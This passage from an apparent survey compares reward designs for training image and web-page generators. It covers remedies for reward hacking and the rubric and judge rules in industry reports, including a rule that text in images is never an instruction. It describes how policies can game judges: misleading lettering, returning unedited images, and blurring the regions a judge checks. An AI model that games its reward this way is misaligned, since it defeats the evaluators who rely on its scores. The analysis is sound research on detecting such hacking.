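Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, use example pictures to keep the reward honest. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and had another generator, Qwen-Image, make reference pictures for the training prompts. When the policy's pictures scored higher on average than the references, they took this as a sign of hacking. They then retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to minimise

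$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-R(x_{\text{gen}}))\big].$$

Raising the scores of the references and lowering those of the policy's pictures removes the reward for any feature that distinguishes the policy's pictures from the references, such as garish colour.

The text reward comes from a fixed program that can't be retrained this way, so they instead added the CLIP similarity between each picture and a reference picture. The text result therefore reflects the effect of adding a second criterion, not of using an adversarial reward.

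Twelve expert evaluators compared the results on 100 prompts for each reward. With PickScore, the adversarial version and ordinary Flow-GRPO reached almost the same reward (22.78 and 22.82), but the adversarial version won 70 percent of comparisons on image quality. With the text reward, both methods reached an accuracy of 0.91, and the adversarial version, which used references, won 85.3 percent of comparisons on aesthetics.

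Both versions were still worse than the untrained model in some way. The adversarial PickScore version won 72.6 percent of comparisons on aesthetics but did worse on image quality. The text version's images followed their prompts better but looked slightly less attractive.

One version replaces PickScore with a small classifier that learns to tell reference pictures from the policy's pictures, using features from the vision network DINOv2. It examines the whole picture and random patches. Nobody states a criterion in words, and the classifier doesn't receive the prompt. Evaluators nevertheless preferred the trained model to the original on aesthetics, image quality and agreement with the prompt, with a win rate of 72.4 percent on aesthetics. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, although the reward measured neither.

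This is strong evidence that a reward can be safe without spelling out its criteria. "Look like these pictures" would be a very vague instruction, but the pictures show good hands, lighting and lettering together, including properties that a checklist might omit.

### Scoring a whole set of pictures

To protect the variety that single-picture scorers miss, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use a reward for the whole set, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A vision network turns each picture into a list of features. With $\mu$ for the average features and $\Sigma$ for their covariance, the distance between generated pictures $g$ and real pictures $r$ is

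$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

Lower is better. If the generated pictures become too alike, their features vary less than those of real pictures and the distance grows.

Computing FID on a fresh set of images for every update would be too slow. Li and colleagues therefore keep a set of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them with new ones and recompute FID. Each of the 50 new images receives the negative of this FID as its reward. They refresh the whole set every 10 steps.

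A generator of ImageNet pictures, which takes a category such as a dog breed instead of a written prompt, had an FID of 8.30 before training on a reward. Training on ImageReward until the reward stopped rising worsened the FID to 34.26, and the pictures became alike and developed strange rainbow patterns. Training on the set reward improved it to 5.77, but that reward was FID itself, so part of this contrast is expected. A related distance based on DINOv2 features also improved, from 230 to 165, but no one voted on which pictures were better.

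A single reward for 50 pictures doesn't show which ones are good and which are bad. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* addresses this by removing one picture at a time and checking whether FID gets worse. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) instead estimates each picture's effect from the slope of FID.

Other methods encourage variety without using real pictures. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports up to 18 percent more semantic diversity at matched quality. *TMPO* (2026) trains the policy to match a distribution of rewards instead of maximising the reward, so the policy can keep producing several kinds of good picture. A diversity bonus is itself a proxy, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) limits the bonus because a policy may exploit it at the expense of the main task.

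### What the remedies give up

The main drawback of the ordinary KL penalty is slower training. In the GenEval runs above, the policy trained with it was well behind the others after the same number of steps, although longer training can close the gap, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

A strong penalty can also keep a policy from learning things that the base model can't do. He et al. trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then tested on prompts for ten. The base model succeeded 1 percent of the time, GRPO with a strong penalty 9 percent, GRPO without a penalty 28 percent, and GARDO 38 percent. However, GARDO depends on extra scorers, which may take too much computation to run for video.

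The methods that use reference pictures need good examples. Mao and colleagues' classifier needed few, since 200 references gave about the same similarity to the reference pictures as 1,000 did. But the choice of examples determines what the policy learns. With anime references, the same method turned Stable Diffusion 3 into an anime generator. A policy that learns from Qwen-Image's pictures will probably pick up that model's tendencies too, including its faults. FID similarly depends on its real pictures, so ordinary photographs would be a poor standard for someone who wants posters.

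GRPO-Guard needs no examples or extra scorers, and its full version slowed the rise of the reward only slightly. But it adds no information about what people want, which may be why it left more damage in the GenEval run.

### Delay or a different end point

A remedy could improve the pictures at a given step just by slowing training down. Comparing runs at equal reward rules that out, and both GRPO-Guard and the adversarial PickScore still give better pictures in that comparison. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if training continued. GRPO-Guard's clipping limits each update but doesn't change which policy has the highest reward, so in theory further training could still produce the same bad pictures.

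A fixed KL penalty changes the theoretical end point of training, but a run can appear free of reward hacking long before it gets there. He and colleagues also trained with another algorithm, DiffusionNFT, and a KL penalty. Between steps 400 and 1,200, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and PickScore fell from 22.54 to 21.96, below the base model's 22.40. The penalty had only delayed some of the hacking it seemed to have prevented at step 400.

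GARDO's resets should weaken its anchor over time. If every rollout received the penalty and training reached its optimum before each reset, then after $k$ rounds the result would be

$$p_k(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(kR(x)/\beta\big),$$

which is the same as a single run with a penalty $k$ times weaker. The text run fits this, though the decline was small: between steps 600 and 1,400, HPSv3 slipped from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.6 to 21.0.

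DDRL keeps its stored data throughout training, so its anchor stays fixed. Doubling the training from 128 to 256 iterations raised the video reward from 0.604 to 0.627, and Ye and colleagues report no loss of preference in further votes. This is encouraging, but the run was still short. The ImageNet study is the only one here that trained both alternatives until their rewards levelled off, so it is the best evidence of a different end point, but it replaced the reward entirely. Updating the reward during training doesn't guarantee a stable end point either, since some *CoRe* video runs gained motion and then lost it.

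### Changing the optimiser and the criterion together

None of these studies compares a vague reward with an explicit one on the same prompts, each with and without a remedy. GRPO-Guard comes closest by testing one correction on three rewards. On Stable Diffusion, the correction raised the independent score by 0.05 with GenEval, 0.04 with PickScore and 0.11 with the text reward. But the prompts and training length changed along with the reward, so the differences don't show whether explicit criteria need the correction more. Ye and colleagues tested each of their training methods on two video rewards, but both rewards were averages of automatic scores.

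Other experiments compare the remedy with adding criteria to the reward. He and colleagues trained one policy on a mixture of 80 percent text accuracy, 10 percent aesthetic score and 10 percent ImageReward, without a KL penalty. Its text accuracy rose much more slowly than GARDO's. Mao and colleagues combined PickScore with the text reward and reached a text accuracy of 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untrained model's 21.70. Neither team tested its remedy together with the combined reward, so it remains unknown whether a better criterion still helps once the remedy is in place, or whether the two mostly fix the same problems.

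## Reports on whole systems: how image and web-page generators are scored in practice

Researchers who compare rewards try to change one thing at a time, while developers who train a complete image or web-page generator have to choose all the criteria, the data, the judge and the training method together. The developers' technical reports show which criteria practitioners now use, but contain few tests of whether each one helps.

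### Rules that address known failures

*WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a model that Tencent built to generate and edit pictures in its WeChat app. During reinforcement learning on text prompts, four vision-language judges separately score how well a picture matches the prompt, how attractive it is, how well it renders text and how natural it looks. The prompt-matching judge uses per-prompt rubrics modelled on *RubricRL*. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes an NVIDIA system that makes pictures, web pages and documents. One judge scores its image generator's rollouts from 0 to 10 on each of six aspects of how well they match the prompt, and on technical quality.

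Many of the developers' rules correspond to failures that other researchers had already found. The developers don't always give their reasons, so the last column is partly interpretation.

| Rule | Source | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the rubric before any picture exists, and the judge uses it for every rollout of the prompt | *WeLM-Image* | A standard that shifts from one rollout to the next |
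| The naturalness judge looks for plastic or over-smoothed textures, repeated small patterns, incoherent details and implausibly even lighting | *WeLM-Image* | Synthetic-looking surfaces that other scores miss |
| Each prompt has a label for whether text could reasonably appear, and correct optional text costs nothing | *WeLM-Image* | Garbled lettering where none was needed, and blanket bans that also punish shop signs |
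| Text in a picture is content, never an instruction | *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* | Writing that manipulates the judge |
| Alignment grades ignore beauty, and the quality grade ignores the prompt | *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* | Attractive pictures that leave out requested objects |
| Blur, grain and stylisation cost nothing if the prompt asks for them | *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* | Drift towards one photographic look |
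| A 6 is a normal pass, and 9 or 10 means exceptional accuracy | *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* | Lenient judges that give most pictures nearly full marks |

NVIDIA's rule about text should stop a judge from obeying a written request for ten points, but it probably doesn't cover all misleading text. The lettering that misled LLaVA about the number of turtles gave no instructions, so a judge could follow the rule and still take the word "six" as evidence of six animals. Tencent's text judge handles this more directly by penalising any visible text when the prompt's label rules text out. When the prompt allows text, a caption that helps an image's score could still go unpenalised.

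Tencent's developers also found that better wording was not enough to catch some faults. General-purpose judges were weak at noticing malformed shapes and faulty strokes, especially in Chinese characters, so the team trained a separate detector for each. To make training data for the shape detector, they told a vision-language model the broad type of deformation in a picture, which enabled it to locate and explain the fault.

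### What each reward leaves out

NVIDIA's judge separates prompt-following from technical quality so strictly that some properties have no clear place in the reward. The alignment grades exclude beauty and anatomy. The quality grade covers sharpness, noise, compression, clean edges, useful detail and "obvious generation defects", but excludes visual appeal. The reward therefore doesn't measure beauty, and a hand with six fingers lowers it only if the judge counts the hand as an obvious defect.

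The omission argument implies that both are at risk, especially since NVIDIA trained without a KL penalty. The fairly short training run of 400 updates may have limited any damage.

Tencent's reward covers both properties. Its aesthetic reward combines the shape detector with a model trained on pairwise comparisons of composition, lighting, colour harmony, texture and overall appeal. These criteria are still fairly vague, but, as in the Arena study, a checklist may work better alongside a vague standard than on its own.

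The developers also vary the weights by type of prompt, much as the Arena study applied its constraints only to strict prompts. They give more weight to text rendering on typography prompts, and to aesthetics and malformed shapes on portraits.

Both teams avoid groups of rollouts with nearly equal scores because GRPO would magnify the tiny differences between them. Tencent's developers test each prompt before training and keep it only if its scores vary enough and their average is neither too high nor too low. NVIDIA's developers check each group during training and replace it if the best and worst alignment grades are less than 2 points apart on the 10-point scale.

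The second filter checks only alignment. If all 32 pictures for a prompt show the right objects but half have visible defects, the filter discards the whole group, so the model learns nothing from the difference in quality.

### When a good score cannot make up for a bad one

In a plain weighted sum, polish can make up for a missing object, as in the honeybee example. NVIDIA's developers therefore cap the alignment score when an important grade is very low. With grades $s_k$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the uncapped score is

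$$\bar r_{\text{align}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where the sums cover only the aspects that apply to the prompt. Subjects and their number have a weight of 0.35, attributes 0.25 and layout 0.15. If the grade for subjects and number is 3 or lower, the alignment score cannot exceed 0.35. The total reward is 70 percent alignment and 30 percent quality.

Suppose the prompt asks for four brown giraffes to the left of a stop sign, and the picture has the right colours and layout but the wrong number of giraffes. The table shows two grades the judge might give for number, with full marks for colour and layout.

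| Grade for subjects and number | Alignment without cap | Alignment with cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The cap stops the other grades from offsetting the wrong count, but it also introduces a sharp drop in the alignment score, so one point of noise in the judge's grade can now move the score by 0.37 instead of 0.05.

For image editing, Tencent's developers multiply by the score for following the instruction, $r_P$:

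$$r_{\text{edit}} = r_P\,(0.4 + 0.4\,r_C + 0.2\,r_Q).$$

Here $r_C$ measures how well the edit preserves the rest of the picture, and $r_Q$ measures its visual quality. The obvious exploit is to return the original picture unchanged, which preserves everything. That output could score 0.67 under a simple average of the three scores, but it scores 0 under this formula if the judge gives no credit for following the instruction.

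The formula's score changes smoothly, without a sudden drop like the one in NVIDIA's. But the formula applies no penalty when the judge marks a criterion as impossible to assess, so a policy might gain by blurring or covering the part of the picture that the judge needs to check.

### Web pages that have to run first

For web pages, the first requirement is that the code works. Jiang, Cai and colleagues built this into the reward in *WebGen-R1* (2026), which trains a 7-billion-parameter language model to write websites with several pages. A program first checks the files and tries to build the site. If either step fails, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is

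$$R = s_{\text{looks}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{errors}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{format}}.$$

GPT-4o grades screenshots from 0 to 5, using a written description of each score. The second term is 1 if the site runs without logged errors, and the third is 1 if the model puts its reasoning in the required format.

The developers compared supervised training on 600 example websites, reinforcement learning, and a combination of the two. An automated agent tested whether the sites worked by clicking buttons, filling in forms and moving between pages.

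| Training | Tests passed | Sites that rendered |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.6% | 30.6% |
| Supervised only | 20.1% | 30.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| Both | 29.2% | 95.9% |

Together, the two stages made far more sites render. Reinforcement learning by itself did not, even though a site that failed to build earned nothing. (The 95.9 percent is not a whole number of the benchmark's 101 tasks, so the developers may have left some sites out of the count.)

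The functional part of the reward checks little of what a website does. A button that does nothing usually produces no error, so it isn't penalized. A site with errors loses only 0.1, while one grade for looks is worth a full point.

The test results by category fit this weighting. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, passed almost the same share of tests overall, but with a different balance:

| Type of test | Base model | WebGen-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
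|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.0% | 15.9% | 24.7% |
| Data display | 3.6% | 30.4% | 37.3% |
| Design | 0.0% | 54.9% | 33.3% |
| All tests | 1.6% | 29.2% | 30.3% |

Training improved functions much less than it improved design, though the functions of the games in *CogEvol* didn't improve at all. The category results don't include the model after supervised training alone, so we can't tell from them how much of the imbalance came from the reward.

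Jiang and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each of the two small terms and found that larger weights on the error check generally lowered both the grade for looks and the share of sites that rendered. An explicit pass-or-fail check can evidently reduce the influence of a more informative score. A program that operates the page, like the one in *CogEvol*, would test functions more directly, but the developers considered this too slow and expensive for training.

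### Grading pages alone or side by side

The two image systems differ in whether the judge compares pictures. Tencent gives its alignment judge all the rollouts for a prompt together, to make small differences easier to see and reduce variation between calls. NVIDIA instructs its judge to grade each picture independently and never rank them.

The closest test comes from *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a screenshot of a web page. The model can then "polish" its first attempt by comparing the rendered page with the original and correcting the code. The table shows how often polishing brought the page closer to the original after training with different rewards.

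| Reward for polishing | Real pages | Average of real and synthetic pages |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 76% | 82.5% |
| Absolute score from a judge | 75% | 83.0% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 78% | 85.5% |
| Side-by-side comparison with every other rollout | 79% | 86.0% |

The comparisons did better than the absolute score, but the benchmark has only 200 pages. The best comparison led by six pages, and comparing every rollout with every other accounts for just one of them.

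The comparisons also needed a better judge than the general-purpose model GLM-4.5V, which agreed with people on only 62 percent of 100 comparisons before extra training and 94 percent after it. Results were about 3 percent worse when the model made the comparisons without it. The absolute scores probably also came from a judge without the extra training, so the table may combine the effects of using comparisons and using a more accurate judge, as in the *Pref-GRPO* experiments.

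Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the comparisons used to train the judge and also scored the polished pages in the evaluation. The policy may therefore have learned some of Gemini's own preferences. In the developers' checks, however, Gemini agreed with people 94 percent of the time on this task.

### Why CLIP failed as a reward for web pages

Yang and colleagues also compared two rewards for the model's first attempt at a page. One was the CLIP similarity between the rendered page and the screenshot. The other was a grade from GLM-4.5V, whose instructions list layout, colours, typography, spacing and fine details but call for one overall score. The figures are the share of pages that a separate judge rated close enough to the original.

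| Reward for the first attempt | Design2Code | Flame |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 72.3% | 85.0% |
| CLIP similarity | 62.0% | 72.2% |
| Grade from GLM-4.5V | 74.6% | 89.0% |

Training with CLIP as the reward made the model clearly worse on both benchmarks, possibly because CLIP scores barely differ between strong and weak models. On Design2Code, GPT-5 reproduced 89.7 percent of pages well enough and the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B only 41.9 percent, but their average CLIP scores were 81.6 and 77.8. CLIP is probably even worse at distinguishing 16 attempts by the same model.

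CLIP did not cause the same damage in *AesCode*, perhaps because of the programmatic checks in that reward.

The benefit of training on the GLM-4.5V grade is less certain than the harm from training on CLIP. *UI2Code^N* reports two different Design2Code scores for the supervised model, 72.3 percent in one table and 79.3 percent in the main results, where five repeated evaluations all fell between 78.7 and 79.9. Against the 79.3 baseline, training on the GLM-4.5V grade also lowered the score. On Flame, both tables give a baseline of 85.0, so the improvement is the same whichever table is used.

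The finished model, trained with side-by-side comparisons, does better on Design2Code, scoring 88.6 percent. Four judges each scored it 6 to 10 points above the supervised model. Two people compared its pages with GPT-5's on 80 difficult examples and preferred the finished model's pages in 56 percent of cases, with 16 percent ties. These votes support the finished system, but the comparison left out the supervised model, so it doesn't show what the reward contributed.

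### Gains from everything else

In these systems, choices unrelated to the criteria often affect the results at least as much as the reward does. When Yang and colleagues added real web pages to their reinforcement learning data, the success rate for polishing real pages rose from 65 to 80 percent, while changing the reward design moved it by at most 4 points. In *WebGen-R1*, with the reward unchanged, increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 2 to 32 raised the share of tests passed from 22.4 to 34.8 percent.

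The image systems provide less direct evidence about their rewards. NVIDIA's tests compare the image generator alone with versions of the full system, which plans the picture, generates several candidates and picks the best. The full system raised the score on *GenEval 2* from 31.7 to 52.6 without changing the generator, so none of that gain came from a better training reward.

Tencent finished by compressing the model to run in 8 denoising steps instead of 50. This raised its score on the general benchmark Qwen-Image-Bench from 54.2 to 56.0 but lowered its score on another, OneIG-Bench, from 0.534 to 0.520. Differences of this size between finished models are therefore weak evidence about the four judges used earlier in training.

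The evaluations also share parts with the rewards. In *WebGen-R1*, GPT-4o grades the sites' appearance in both training and evaluation, and it also runs the agent that tests them. Three web developers rated 101 generated sites, and their ratings correlated with the reward at 0.76. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary sites but, as in the medical experiments, may not last through training. In *UI2Code^N*, the model's developers created the polishing benchmark and one of the four benchmarks for first attempts.

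A technical report that describes no exploits is only weak evidence that none occurred. To find an image generator's exploits, someone would have to examine high-scoring rollouts for faults that the judge cannot detect, as actively as the *CogEvol* team tested its games. NVIDIA's developers kept complete records of their rollouts for auditing, so such a search would be possible even after training.
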